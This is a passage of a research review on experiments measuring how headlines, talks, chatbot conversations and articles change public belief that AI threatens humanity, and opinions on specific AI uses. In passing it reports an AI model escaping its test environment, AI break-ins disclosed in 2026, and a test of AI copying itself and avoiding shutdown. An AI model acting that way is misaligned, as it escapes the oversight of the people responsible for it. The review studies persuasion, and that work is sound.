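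The decoy's result probably shows less than it appears to. A reader who replied to AI Impacts pointed out that the text makes a good case that AI will change music, so a person can honestly call it compelling without thinking it has anything to do with extinction. The samples were also small, since 500 people divided among eleven texts is about 45 per text, of whom perhaps 16 changed their answer. The average argument changed the difference between the number of people who raised their answer and the number who lowered it by about two. With so few people, chance can easily shift that difference by four or more in either direction. The ranking of the arguments, including the decoy's place, is therefore mostly noise.

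The argument from expert opinion ranked last, though campaigners use it constantly and the 2023 statement depends on it. In the wording AI Impacts published, the typical expert often puts the chance of extinction or similar disempowerment at, for example, 0.4% to 5%. The typical respondent had started at 11%, so a respondent who trusts experts should lower their estimate after reading this. A poll that counts only increases as persuasion would record that person as unmoved, even though they deferred to the experts.

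The arguments that did best were about what people would do with AI, for instance that it will help them build catastrophic weapons or let some humans impose a future the rest would hate. The argument that AI will outcompete humanity like a superior species ranked lower. With 45 people per text, the difference could be due to chance, but it agrees with Quinnipiac's finding that more Americans worry about humans using AI to cause harm than about AI acting alone.

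### Attaching the counterarguments

In its first small poll, AI Impacts printed counterarguments under each argument. For example, the claim that a smarter "species" will dominate humans, as humans dominate other animals, was followed by the objection that elephants are much more intelligent than beetles and have not obviously dominated them. Of the 40 respondents, 21 lowered their probability estimate, 7 raised it and 12 left it unchanged. If increases and decreases were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would happen about one time in eighty. After the group removed the counterarguments, estimates rose overall.

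This is the most interesting result in the polls and one of the least certain. The versions with and without counterarguments appeared in different polls instead of being randomly assigned, and the polls may have differed in other ways. The objections also always came last, just before the second question. A reader of the blog suggested adding a reply to each objection, which would show whether the content of the objections mattered or only their position.

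If the effect is real, it affects how to read every other trial in this section. Hoes and Gilardi, and Hou and colleagues, gave people warnings that nobody contradicted, and in a real debate such warnings may have a weaker effect or the opposite one. People who lowered their answers in response to the objections weren't necessarily making an error. The average first answer in these polls was 24%, far above the typical expert's, so they were mostly moving toward the experts.

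Counterarguments are the closest tests of reassurance about catastrophe. Researchers have tested reassurance more directly on narrower questions. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025, *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*) showed a representative sample of 2,142 Americans either positive or negative messages about AI's effect on the environment. The positive message made people more optimistic about that effect, less favorable to regulation and more favorable to government subsidies for AI-based technology. This reassurance worked on a topic where people can picture both the benefits and the harms. Hoes and Gilardi had one group read about AI's benefits, which might have shown whether good news also lowers belief in the threat, but the main text reports no such result.

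### Stories, pilots and dials

Other work on short texts is less useful for judging the size of the effect, because it relied on people's own reports of how much their concern had changed. In a pilot study by Wilson, people spent about three minutes on an explainer about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. Afterward, 52% said they had become moderately or much more concerned about catastrophic risks from AI. *Effective AI Outreach*, a second write-up of the pilot, puts the share reporting any increase at 79%.

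These figures look very large next to the 20% who moved up in the AI Impacts poll. But Wilson's participants reported their own change, and Jordan and colleagues found that people often misjudge whether their answer has changed. Here the error probably inflates the figures, because people who have just read an alarming article at a researcher's request know it is polite to say that it made them more concerned.

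Stories about individual victims seem to raise concern about AI more than stories with statistics. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* reports a project led by Tabi Ward in which 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia read one short story about a harm from AI, such as biased facial recognition, deepfakes or the design of chemical weapons. Some versions followed one victim and others gave numbers. Concern rose after every story, but significantly more after those about an individual victim, apparently because readers found them more vivid. The write-up mentions no group that read nothing, so being asked twice might explain part of the general rise, but it wouldn't explain the difference between the two versions.

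The most compelling story was about the victim of a nerve agent designed by an AI, and it was the only story set in a hypothetical future. So a warning can be compelling without describing something that has already happened, but it does seem to need a particular victim. That is a difficulty for warnings about extinction, which would affect everyone.

In July and August 2026, just after the break-ins became public, the campaign consulting firm Engagious tested whole storylines with *dial tests*, in which a focus group turns a dial to show approval or disapproval from moment to moment. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (Engagious, 2026) reports that conservative and liberal men and women responded to a sequence that started with current problems such as jobs and harm to children, went on to the OpenAI model that escaped its test environment, and reached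 catastrophe only at the end. The consultants were looking for support for safety rules, and people can approve of a speech without believing its conclusion. The tests also had no control group, so they can't show that anybody changed their mind. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) found that existential risk performed worst of the themes tested on 1,063 people, which may be why a consultant would save it for last.

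### Size, direction and question

The three main sets of trials used different scales, so the table gives each change as a share of its scale's length. The packet figures compare people who read the Doomsday packet with people who read the neutral packets.

| Text | What people judged | Change | Share of the scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five headlines, February 2024 | AI will or could cause a catastrophe, 1 to 5 | +0.28 | 7% |
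| Five headlines, June 2024 | The same, 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 6% |
| Five headlines, June 2024 | The same, 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 3% |
| Seven to eight pages, January–May 2026 | Humans may lose control of AI, five steps | +0.21 to +0.58 | 5% to 15% |
| One argument of a few lines, 2024 | Probability of extinction or similar, 0 to 100% | +1.3 points | 1% |

On this evidence, warnings presented without a rebuttal strengthen the belief that AI threatens humanity. Short warnings have a small effect rather than none, although the 1% in the last row could be mostly noise.

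The texts change people's answers less when the question is more exact. They shift answers about whether AI "could" cause a catastrophe or whether humans "may" lose control, but have little effect when people have to give a probability. That would make sense if a text mainly persuades people that a disaster is conceivable. But the most exact question also came with the shortest text, and a few lines would presumably do less than eight pages whatever the question was. Comparing these trials cannot separate the effect of the question from the effect of the text's length.

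A single trial can compare answers to both kinds of question if it gives everyone the same text. The June 2024 experiment did this with 4,800 people and the same five headlines. Hoes and Gilardi have made their data public on the Harvard Dataverse, so anyone could check whether the headlines changed how likely people thought a catastrophe was. Neither they nor the other two teams surveyed participants again, so the data can't show whether any change lasted until the following week.

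## Talks, conversations and repeated messages

If a few headlines barely change people's belief that AI threatens humanity, the belief may be hard to change, or the headlines may have been a weak argument. Giving people more time with the argument helps to tell which. If the headlines were the problem, an hour with a good speaker should do more than a page of text, and some of the change should last a month. The studies that gave people more time with arguments about this threat had no control group, and the studies with good control groups and follow-ups were about other subjects.

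### An hour at Harvard

The event that Kestin and Soares studied in March 2026 began with a 13-minute talk by Soares. Kestin then questioned him on stage for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13. Kestin had collected objections beforehand and asked, for example, whether language models might understand human goals better than earlier kinds of AI because they learn from human data. Unlike readers of most short warnings, the audience heard some pushback, but the average probability they gave still rose by 6.4 points.

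Inconsistent answers are very unlikely to explain the rise. Of the 35 people who changed their answer, 29 moved up and 6 moved down. If they had switched at random, a split at least this uneven would happen about once in 8,500 tries.

A bigger worry is that 40 of the 129 people who filled in the first survey have no matching second one. If none of those 40 changed their minds, the average rise among everyone who started was about 4.4 points, and if some of their scores fell, it was even smaller. The people who answered the second survey may also have felt some pressure to agree with a speaker they had just spent an hour with, although the survey was anonymous.

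The missing control group matters less here than it would in a study lasting months, because little else is likely to change a person's mind within an hour. A control group would mostly have shown the effect of answering the same question twice. Organizers of a popular talk could easily create one by assigning seats by lottery and also surveying the people who didn't get one.

Self-selection could have raised or lowered the measured effect. People who go to hear an argument are probably open to it, but these people already put the probability of disaster at about 50% on average, so many had less room to raise their estimates than an ordinary audience. Soares was the speaker and co-wrote the study, so he had an interest in a large effect, though the paper does include results that don't help his case, such as the ones for self-described experts.

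| How much people said they had heard before | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Newcomers moved most, and they also became more confident in their answers. The groups had started from similar probabilities, so a ceiling effect doesn't explain the pattern. But Kestin and Soares asked about familiarity only after the event, so people who were surprised by the talk may have rated their earlier knowledge lower than people who were unmoved by it. That could produce much of the difference between the groups even if prior knowledge had no effect. In the expert row, only two people changed their answer.

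### Articles, videos and a deliberative poll

In 2023 the Existential Risk Observatory published a study by Alexia Georgiadis of news articles and videos about AI and extinction. She ran ten surveys in the United States and the Netherlands with 50 people each. Participants estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction in the next century, read or watched one item, and then estimated it again. The average estimate rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. The rise in percentage points was about the same as at Harvard, though from a much lower start, and there was again no control group.

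Georgiadis also asked people to rank the events most likely to cause extinction. Depending on the item, between 26% and 64% of participants ranked AI higher afterward or mentioned it for the first time. This measure would almost certainly show an effect even if nobody were convinced, because people who have just watched a video about AI and extinction will think of AI when a survey asks about causes of extinction. It also counts only increases, so people who change their answers at random add to the apparent effect.

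Videos raised awareness more than articles did, by about 4.8 points on average. Two readers of the study disagreed about why a CNN clip did especially well. One credited Stephen Hawking's reputation, and the other credited the smooth delivery of another speaker, James Barrat. With 50 people per item, it's hard to tell whether the clip was more effective than the others. Georgiadis didn't measure how long the effects lasted. Controlled trials of films or videos about AI extinction are still hard to find.

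A *deliberative poll* gives people more information and discussion than a video does. Organizers survey a representative sample, give people balanced material, have them discuss it in small groups and question competing experts, then survey them again. In 2023, Meta held one with 393 Americans on how AI chatbots should behave. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) combined the 34 proposals from Meta's poll with 31 proposals on taxes, benefits, voting and climate from other deliberative polls. It had 4,088 Americans discuss a set of these proposals with a chatbot for about ten minutes, while a control group chatted about travel.

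Opinions on the AI proposals moved by an average of 1.3 points on a scale from 0 to 10, compared with 0.94 for the other subjects. Both figures count movement in either direction, so they include some ordinary inconsistency. Still, the average opinion tended to move in the same direction as in the original deliberative polls, which did not happen in the control group. People's opinions about AI therefore don't seem unusually rigid, but the proposals covered questions such as how humanlike a chatbot should be, which are very different from the question of human extinction.

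### What a conversation adds

Much better evidence on conversation comes from research on chatbots that argue about politics. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults talked with chatbots that tried to persuade them on one of 707 political issues. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Compared with a control group, participants moved 9.4 points toward the chatbot's side on a 100-point scale, and those who had disagreed at first moved 15.2 points.

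Some participants instead read a 200-word message written by a chatbot, which moved them by 6.1 or 6.9 points, depending on the model. A conversation with the same model had an effect 41% or 52% larger. If that ratio held for the threat belief, the 0.2 to 0.3 standard deviations that five headlines produced in 2024 would become roughly 0.3 to 0.45 for a nine-minute conversation. In a November 2026 experiment on economic policy, one openly persuasive conversation moved people by 0.36 standard deviations. On this rough guess, the threat belief would respond to conversation about as much as an ordinary political opinion does, which could be tested directly at low cost.

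Much of the persuasion in conversations comes from facts. Hackenburg and colleagues found that each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. In *Just the Facts* (2026), a study of conversations about conspiracy theories, a chatbot that only supplied relevant facts and counterarguments, with no instruction to persuade, lowered belief by 11.6 points. A chatbot that had to persuade without evidence was far less effective. Someone arguing that AI could end humanity can cite evidence about how current systems behave, but the central claim is a prediction, so they may run out of facts sooner than someone arguing about housing policy.

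Most work on conspiracy theories tries to lower belief, while campaigners who warn about AI want to raise it, but conversations with a chatbot can do either. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had a chatbot argue for or against a conspiracy theory with 3,996 Americans who were unsure about it. Belief moved substantially in both directions. The chatbot became much worse at promoting the theories when told to use only accurate information, and later corrections could undo the increase in belief. The belief that AI threatens humanity isn't a conspiracy theory, but many people are similarly unsure about it, and the corrections resemble the counterarguments that seemed to cancel the warnings in the first AI Impacts poll.

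Human speakers would probably do less well than these chatbots. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), people typed back and forth for a median of 14 minutes about a British policy with either an AI or a human persuader. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, reports that the AIs moved people's views about 5 points more than champion debaters and professional canvassers did. The gap probably has more to do with what the chatbot types than with its being a machine, because Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) found in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* that such chats work even when people think the AI is human. None of these experiments measured the other advantages of a speaker on a stage, such as a voice and a reputation.

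The Harvard audience also knew what Soares wanted them to believe, but it is unclear whether that weakens persuasion. In *Just the Facts*, telling people that the AI would try to persuade them made no detectable difference, and belief still fell by 9.1 points. But in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026), a short warning cut the change in people's views by about half across two experiments with 3,208 Americans.

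The two results may not conflict. Orchinik and Rand's warning went further than announcing an intention by telling people that the chatbot might present information selectively. Their topics were also political questions with reasonable arguments on both sides, and Orchinik and Rand suggest that warnings may work differently for factual beliefs such as conspiracy theories. The belief that AI threatens humanity resembles both kinds, because it is a factual claim about the future but nobody can look up the answer. If it behaves like a political opinion, critics who accuse AI companies of exaggerating the danger for their own benefit are giving the public a warning much like Orchinik and Rand's.

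### What is left after a month

Hackenburg and colleagues questioned participants again a month later and found that 36% to 42% of the immediate effect remained. In a separate study, chats about the 2024 American presidential election moved Trump supporters almost 4 points toward Kamala Harris, and about a third of the persuasive effect remained after a month (Vanguard, *AI chatbots can influence voters*, 2025). David Rand, a senior author of both studies, told reporters that evidence of any effect lasting a month is "comparatively rare" in social science.

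Other subjects give very different results. The best-known study of conspiracy beliefs, by Costello, Pennycook and Rand in 2024, found that a conversation lowered belief by about 20% on average and that the drop had not faded two months later. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) found that changes in moral judgments lasted at least 14 days. The effects in *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026) had disappeared by the follow-up, which took place later than the two weeks often used in earlier studies. Researchers therefore have no general rate of decay to apply to the belief that AI threatens humanity.

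A change in confidence may also outlast the conversation. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports that conversations in which an AI tried to strengthen or weaken people's political views lowered their confidence for up to 21 days, but showed no sign of raising it. At Harvard, by contrast, average confidence rose from 2.72 to 3.02 on a five-point scale. The difference may come from the topics, or from the Harvard audience, many of whom had come to hear a case they already found plausible.

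If the threat belief faded the way the British political opinions did, 2.3 to 2.7 of the 6.4 points at Harvard would remain after a month. A follow-up survey of 89 people could easily miss a change that small.

The same arithmetic applies to repeated talks. Suppose a talk adds 6 points and 40% of any gain survives each month. Someone who attended a talk every month would be up 6 points after the first, 8.4 after the second (6 × 0.4 + 6) and about 9.4 after the third. Their gain would approach 10 points, or 6 / (1 − 0.4), just after each talk and fall to 4 just before the next. These figures are generous because they assume the tenth talk adds as much as the first. People at Harvard who had already heard a great deal rose by only 3 points. If each talk added 3 points, the gain would eventually rise and fall between 2 and 5 points.

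### Messages that keep coming

Most people come across arguments while doing something else, not at monthly talks. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested something close to this in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The second used an unmodified chatbot, and the third used an unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

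Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question, while the single open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. If the groups were of similar size, the effect of the covert argument is small enough to be chance.

Repeated messages may still persuade people. The covert chatbot could argue only when a user brought up the policy, and many people may go weeks without discussing economic policy with a chatbot. The experiment shows how much of the effect in an ordinary persuasion study comes from making people sit through the argument. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger that persuasive chatbots pose to democracies, because chatbots can't force anyone into such a conversation.

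*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between receiving a message and accepting it, since persuasion requires both. A talk that raises its listeners' average probability by 6 points but reaches one adult in a hundred raises the national average by 0.06 points. Similarly, chatbots beat the best human persuaders in studies, but Tadepalli finds no evidence of comparable AI persuasion outside them.

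Getting people to hear warnings about AI was less of an obstacle in 2026 than it usually is, since most Americans were following the news about a slowdown. Yet belief that AI threatens humanity barely changed on the Reuters/Ipsos question. Following the news is different from following an argument for an hour, though, and a person may read dozens of headlines about AI companies without encountering the reasoning that Soares had 13 minutes to present.

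Repeated warnings about one kind of problem may also fail to raise concern about others. In *Safety Nudges* (2026), chatbot users received warnings during their conversations about possible problems with the AI. Between the first and second weekly surveys, their rating of how correct chatbots are fell from 4.07 to 3.87. Their overall trust in chatbots hardly changed, and their concern about manipulative AI went from 2.56 to 2.49, a difference that could easily be due to chance. People seem to have learned that chatbots make mistakes without becoming more afraid of AI. The warnings never mentioned the end of humanity, so the study is weak evidence about the effects of a campaign that does.

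### Eight weeks of argument between forecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes an exchange that lasted much longer than an hour. In April and May 2023 the institute brought together 22 people who strongly disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The 11 skeptics were mostly superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. The 11 concerned participants were experts recommended by the project's funder, Open Philanthropy, and by people in the effective altruism movement. For eight weeks the participants read, made forecasts and argued online and on video calls. The median skeptic worked on the project for 80 hours and the median concerned participant for 31.

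The skeptics' median probability of a catastrophe rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. The skeptics moved by only 0.02 percentage points, but each group's median moved toward the other's by a fifth of its starting value. The concerned group's median was 250 times the skeptics' at the start and about 170 times at the end. Many participants also said that the arguments weren't why they changed their estimates.

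The institute found moderate evidence against the obvious explanations, such as laziness or misunderstanding. Each side could summarize the other's arguments well. However, a commenter noticed that the skeptics' summary left out the concerned group's opening point, that many things have to go right for humanity to survive. The two groups also agreed on a lot. Both thought it about 90% likely that AI would surpass humans at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100. The skeptics gave a 30% chance of some very bad outcome from AI over the next thousand years, and the concerned group gave 40%.

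The concerned group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the skeptics' was 2450. They differed because the skeptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group reasoned from what happened to large mammals when humans arrived. The groups looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and might bring their views closer, but one of the best they found would close only about 5% of the gap.

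One commenter argued that if a complicated argument can't move people chosen for their good predictions, it is probably a bad argument. This has some merit, but the institute had recruited people because they disagreed strongly, and such people are presumably the hardest to move in either direction. Members of both groups also thought they would learn a lot from seeing whether their own peers changed their minds, which makes it harder for anyone to be the first to change. The exchange is good evidence that more hours don't necessarily persuade committed, well-informed people, but it is much weaker evidence about the newcomers at Harvard, who moved 12 points in one evening.

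The skeptics said that real demonstrations of dangerous abilities would change their minds, but that theoretical arguments mostly wouldn't. One example was METR, an organization that tests AI systems, finding that an AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. The break-ins that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 are much closer to such a demonstration than anything the skeptics had seen by the spring of 2023, though breaking in isn't the same as avoiding shutdown. Asking the same 22 people for their probabilities again would show whether this evidence changed their estimates more than 80 hours of argument did.

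## Comparing the belief with opinions on specific uses of AI

The forecasters whose estimates hardly moved in eight weeks may have been unusually firm in their views on AI catastrophe, or they may be slow to change their minds about anything. Likewise, a small change in the belief that AI threatens humanity, such as 1 point, suggests resistance to persuasion only if a similar message would have changed other opinions, like those on specific uses of AI, by more.

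*Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) describes more support for AI that helps people do their work, as in medical diagnosis, than for AI that replaces human judgment or threatens civil liberties, as in surveillance. But a person can firmly favor AI in hospitals and just as firmly oppose it in policing, so these differences don't show that a message would easily change either opinion. Survey experiments can test whether it would, but they made up only 12.4% (about 31) of the 251 studies in the review.

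### A first chat with a chatbot

*First interactions with generative chatbots shape local but not global sentiments* (Schmidt, Bersch and colleagues, 2025) reports the result that best fits the claim. In April 2023, when many people had never talked to a chatbot, some of its 220 participants talked briefly with one based on GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, and were compared with participants who had no chat. The chat made people less afraid of the chatbot, and they enjoyed it more but were more critical of its abilities. It also made them less afraid of AI in familiar, concrete uses such as medicine, but it did not reduce their fear of AI in more abstract or speculative areas or change their hopes for what AI could do for society.

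The sample is small for such a comparison. If half of the 220 people chatted, the study had 80% power only for effects of at least about 0.38 standard deviations. If the chat really lowered fear by 0.2 standard deviations in both medicine and the abstract areas, the study had a 32% chance of finding a significant effect in each. If the two answers were also unrelated, it would have found a significant effect on medicine but not on the abstract areas about 22% of the time, even though the true effects were identical. Schmidt and colleagues fairly call their study a proof of concept.

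An "abstract or speculative" area could also be something other than the end of humanity. Besides the chatbot itself, the areas included medicine, recruitment and governance, and screening job applicants is a specific use of AI. If the chat calmed people about medicine but not about recruitment, attitudes toward some specific uses would be as hard to change as attitudes toward the abstract areas.

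*P(doom) versus AI optimism*, from June 2023, was well suited to this comparison because the same people gave both kinds of opinion after the same experience. The study randomly selected which participants chatted with ChatGPT, Replika or Anima, then surveyed everyone about AI taking over the world and about whether chatbots and robots would make good companions. Hedrih's article reports participants' overall answers but not the effect of the chat. With about 200 people per group, the study would probably have missed any effect below 0.28 standard deviations.

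*Safety Nudges* reports a pattern similar to the one Schmidt and colleagues found. It tested a browser extension on 45 frequent chatbot users for two weeks. After each chatbot reply, a second language model checks the exchange for 14 kinds of problem, including invented facts, overconfidence and flattery, and a small label under the reply shows whether it found any. Participants came to rate chatbots as less often correct, but their overall trust hardly changed. Nearly all of them also said they had become more aware of the harms AI can do, though their behavior did not clearly change.

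The extension showed people particular bad answers from chatbots, and their opinion of chatbots' answers changed most. This may have little to do with whether people hold general opinions more firmly than specific ones, because evidence about one thing usually changes opinions of that thing most. For the same reason, a warning about extinction should change the belief that AI threatens humanity more than views of hospital software.

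### An article of about 400 words

In 2025 the journal *Science Communication* published a much larger experiment, run in May 2024 with 3,165 Americans. Everyone read a one-sentence definition of AI. The control group then went straight to the questions, while the other participants first read one of two mock news articles. One (426 words), titled "The Benefits of AI: Better Lives for Us All", said AI would bring more accurate diagnoses, more efficient work, safer streets through facial recognition and personalized teaching. The other (405 words) covered the same topics with a negative slant, including warnings that students might never learn to write and might spend more time with devices than with teachers.

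All answers were on scales from 1 to 7. The table gives the difference from the control group.

| Opinion | Benefits article | Risks article |
|---|---|---|
| Future AI will be good for jobs, health care, public safety, education and quality of life (average of five answers) | +0.40 | −0.80 |
| The benefits of AI outweigh the risks | +0.24 | −0.67 |
| Support for developing AI further | +0.24 | −0.67 |
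| Importance of federal regulation | no significant change | +0.21 |
| Science can overcome almost any problem | no significant change | −0.22 |
| Scientists should understand all future problems before releasing more AI | no significant change | +0.31 |

The second and third rows are identical, including the P-values. This may be a coincidence, but it looks like a copying error, so one of them is probably less reliable than the other.

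These are large effects for an article that takes two minutes to read. The P-value of 0.002 for the benefits article's effect on support for AI implies a standard deviation of about 1.8 points. The risks article therefore lowered support by about 0.38 standard deviations, while five headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.2 to 0.3 standard deviations.

Part of the gap may come from who stayed in the study. The researchers ended the survey for anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on the article and excluded people who failed an attention check. That left 829 readers of the benefits article and 877 of the risks article, but 1,330 people in the control group, who had no article to skim. If the researchers assigned equal numbers to each group, they lost about 36% of the people who received an article, which makes the groups hard to compare. If the risks article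 had no effect on people who skimmed it, its effect on everyone who received it was about −0.44 points (0.25 standard deviations), about the same as the effect of the catastrophe headlines on the threat belief.

The article reports the answers about jobs, health care and the other areas as a single average, because people answered them so similarly. Researchers measure such agreement with *Cronbach's alpha*, which approaches 1 as the answers to a set of questions become more closely related. Here it was 0.92. For k questions, the average correlation r between any two of them is

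r = α / (k − α(k − 1)) = 0.92 / (5 − 0.92 × 4) ≈ 0.70

People who expected AI to be good for health care usually expected it to be good for jobs and schools too, so the five questions seem to have measured a general attitude toward AI more than five separate opinions. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that specific attitudes are easier to change than general ones. It shows that a short article can change a fairly general attitude and even slightly lower people's faith in science.

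*Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* tested single-sentence messages in a nationally representative survey. One sentence mentioned that AI could make people safer and improve lives, and another that it brings many dangers and "could spell the end of humanity". Support for developing AI was 58% among people who read neither, 59% among those who read the hopeful sentence and 55% among those who read the frightening one. Pictures of virtual assistants, personal robots or menacing machines from films made no difference. The 3-point drop after the frightening sentence is about 0.06 standard deviations, a sixth of the 405-word article's effect on a similar question. A message's length and detail seem to matter at least as much as which opinion it targets.

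### Jobs lost by 2026, 2030 or 2060

Anil Menon of the University of California, Merced, and Baobao Zhang of Syracuse University found much more resistance to persuasion in a March 2024 survey of 2,440 American adults, described in UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025). Three groups read that experts expected advances in machine learning and robotics to replace workers in many professions, from software engineers and legal clerks to teachers and nurses. The first group read that this would happen by 2026, the second by 2030 and the third by 2060. A control group received no timeline. Participants then estimated when AI would take over their own job and other people's, rated how worried they were, and said whether they supported policies such as limits on automation.

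According to the study abstract in UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug* (2025), forecasts with shorter timelines generally did not increase concern about job loss, nor did they increase support for a universal basic income, limits on automation or money for retraining. Taken together, the three groups who read a forecast were more concerned about unemployment caused by technology than the control group, but no more supportive of any policy.

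The university's news article partly contradicts this. It reports that shorter timelines made people slightly more anxious about losing their jobs, but also that only the 2060 forecast significantly raised worry. The second statement fits the abstract better. Menon and Zhang suggest that people may have found a distant date more credible than a claim of imminent disruption. If so, participants were judging the message rather than ignoring it, and a forecast may have persuaded them less when it seemed too dramatic.

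Menon and Zhang call the public's expectations "remarkably stable", but they acknowledge that their survey can't track how individuals' views change over time. They found that a brief message had small effects, which is different from stability over time. In the Quinnipiac polls, the share of Americans who expected AI to reduce job opportunities rose by 14 points in the year after April 2025, so this opinion can change.

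The study's null results are fairly informative. If the four groups were the same size, each had about 610 people, which gave the study 80% power to detect a difference of about 0.16 standard deviations between any two timelines. Five headlines moved ratings of catastrophe by more than that. But an opinion about when AI will take people's jobs is a prediction about society as a whole, so it is closer to the threat belief than to a view on, for example, whether a hospital should use AI to read scans.

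### Reassurance about government projects

In *Governmental AI projects and perceived trustworthiness*, Kleizen, van Dooren and Verhoest tested opinions about particular uses of AI. They described three hypothetical Belgian federal government projects to every participant in two survey experiments. One would spot potholes, another would predict which tax returns were fraudulent, and the third would track crowds at events through their mobile phones. The researchers also told participants that independent experts had questions about privacy and that it isn't always clear why a computer program makes a decision.

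Some participants then read one or more reassurances, each a few sentences long. In the first experiment, these were about legal supervision, explainable decisions and limits on data collection. In the second, they were that trained civil servants would check every outcome, that officials would study each project for discrimination, and that a tamper-proof record would show who had looked at the data. The researchers measured trust in the projects, support for the policy and people's willingness to let the government use their data.

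The reassurances had little influence. In the second experiment, the messages about discrimination and data security may have helped slightly, but the result wasn't robust. People's earlier attitudes predicted their answers far better than the reassurances did. Those who worried about privacy gave lower answers on all three measures, and those who trusted the government and AI were more willing to give data. GOVTRUST, the University of Antwerp research center where the team works, lists the version published in 2023, whose title refers to "the limits of ethical AI measures".

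Earlier attitudes can predict later trust better than a message does even when the message works. If a reassurance raised everyone's trust by 10 points on a 100-point scale, and trust had ranged from 20 to 80 beforehand, earlier trust would still be far better than the message at predicting who trusted the project afterward. The reassurances hardly changed average trust, which is better evidence against the idea that attitudes toward specific uses of AI are easy to change.

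Interviews by the same team suggest why a message about one project might have little effect. Campaign groups relied on a general idea of how governments use AI and extrapolated from well-known scandals to other projects. They did not seem to evaluate specific projects at all. Some survey participants similarly generalized from their own experience. One described losing benefits because a computer had switched a date between the participant and their mother.

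### Riding in the car

A passenger in a driverless taxi can see for herself whether it stops at the lights, while someone reading an article about it has only a description. In late 2023, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *An Exploration of Users’ Trust in and Willingness to Pay*, took 30 people on their first driverless ride, a 40-minute trip of about 15 kilometers through Guangzhou, China. Their trust rose by 0.74 points on a scale from 1 to 7 (95% interval 0.34 to 1.13). Feys, Rombaut and Vanhaverbeke (2021) also found that the attitudes of 27 people improved after they rode in a partly automated car that let them take their hands off the wheel and their feet off the pedals.

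The Guangzhou study had no control group, and the wording of its questions changed after the ride. People rated statements such as "I would feel safe in the autonomous vehicle" beforehand and "I felt safe in the autonomous vehicle" afterward. A passenger who still distrusts driverless cars in general could honestly agree with the second statement after an uneventful trip, so some of the 0.74 points may reflect how people felt about one ride rather than a change in opinion. The participants were between 18 and 36 years old, and two experimenters sat in the car with them. Nothing went wrong on any of the rides, and Wang and colleagues note that the effect of real failures is still an open question.

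After this favorable experience, willingness to use and pay for driverless taxis rose by 0.69 points among the men but did not clearly rise among the women, of whom there were only 10. A better test would assign people randomly and watch what they do afterward. *When Innovation Meets Resistance* describes a planned field experiment of this kind by researchers at Wuhan and Peking universities. Some people will receive information about how efficient driverless taxis are, others about the jobs the taxis might replace, and the researchers will track how often people use the taxis in the short and long term.

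Surveys also link experience with chatbots to opinions about other uses of AI, but people choose whether to try a chatbot. Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen, who also ran the *Science Communication* experiment, found in *Trust, experience, and innovation* (2025) that having used a chatbot was among the main correlates of concern about what AI might do. *ChatGPT Use Reduces Uncertainty on Healthcare AI* summarizes two survey waves from before and after ChatGPT's release. People who had used ChatGPT were more likely to go from undecided to seeing benefits of AI in health care, although overall opinion became slightly more cautious. The title overstates the finding by presenting the link as an effect of using ChatGPT, because people already warming to the technology were presumably more likely to try it.

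### The sizes side by side

The table expresses each of the main measured changes as a share of its scale so that they can be compared. The figures for the threat belief come from the trials of headlines, reading packets and the Harvard talk.

| What people received | Opinion | Change | Share of the scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Uses and general views of AI** | | | |
| Article on risks, 405 words (*Science Communication*) | AI's impact in five areas | −0.80 | 13% |
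| Article on benefits, 426 words (*Science Communication*) | AI's impact in five areas | +0.40 | 7% |
| One frightening sentence (*Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*) | Support for developing AI | −3 points | 3% |
| A 40-minute driverless ride (Wang and colleagues) | Trust in driverless cars | +0.74 | 12% |
| **The threat belief** | | | |
| Five headlines | AI will or could cause a catastrophe, 1 to 5 | +0.25 to +0.28 | 6% to 7% |
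| Seven to eight pages | Humans may lose control of AI | +0.21 to +0.58 | 5% to 15% |
| A one-hour event | Probability of extinction or similar | +6.4 points | 6% |

The two groups of results overlap almost completely. The numbers in the upper half of the table aren't clearly larger, as they should be if attitudes toward specific uses were much easier to change. This is true even before adding the near-zero results from Belgium and the forecasts about jobs.

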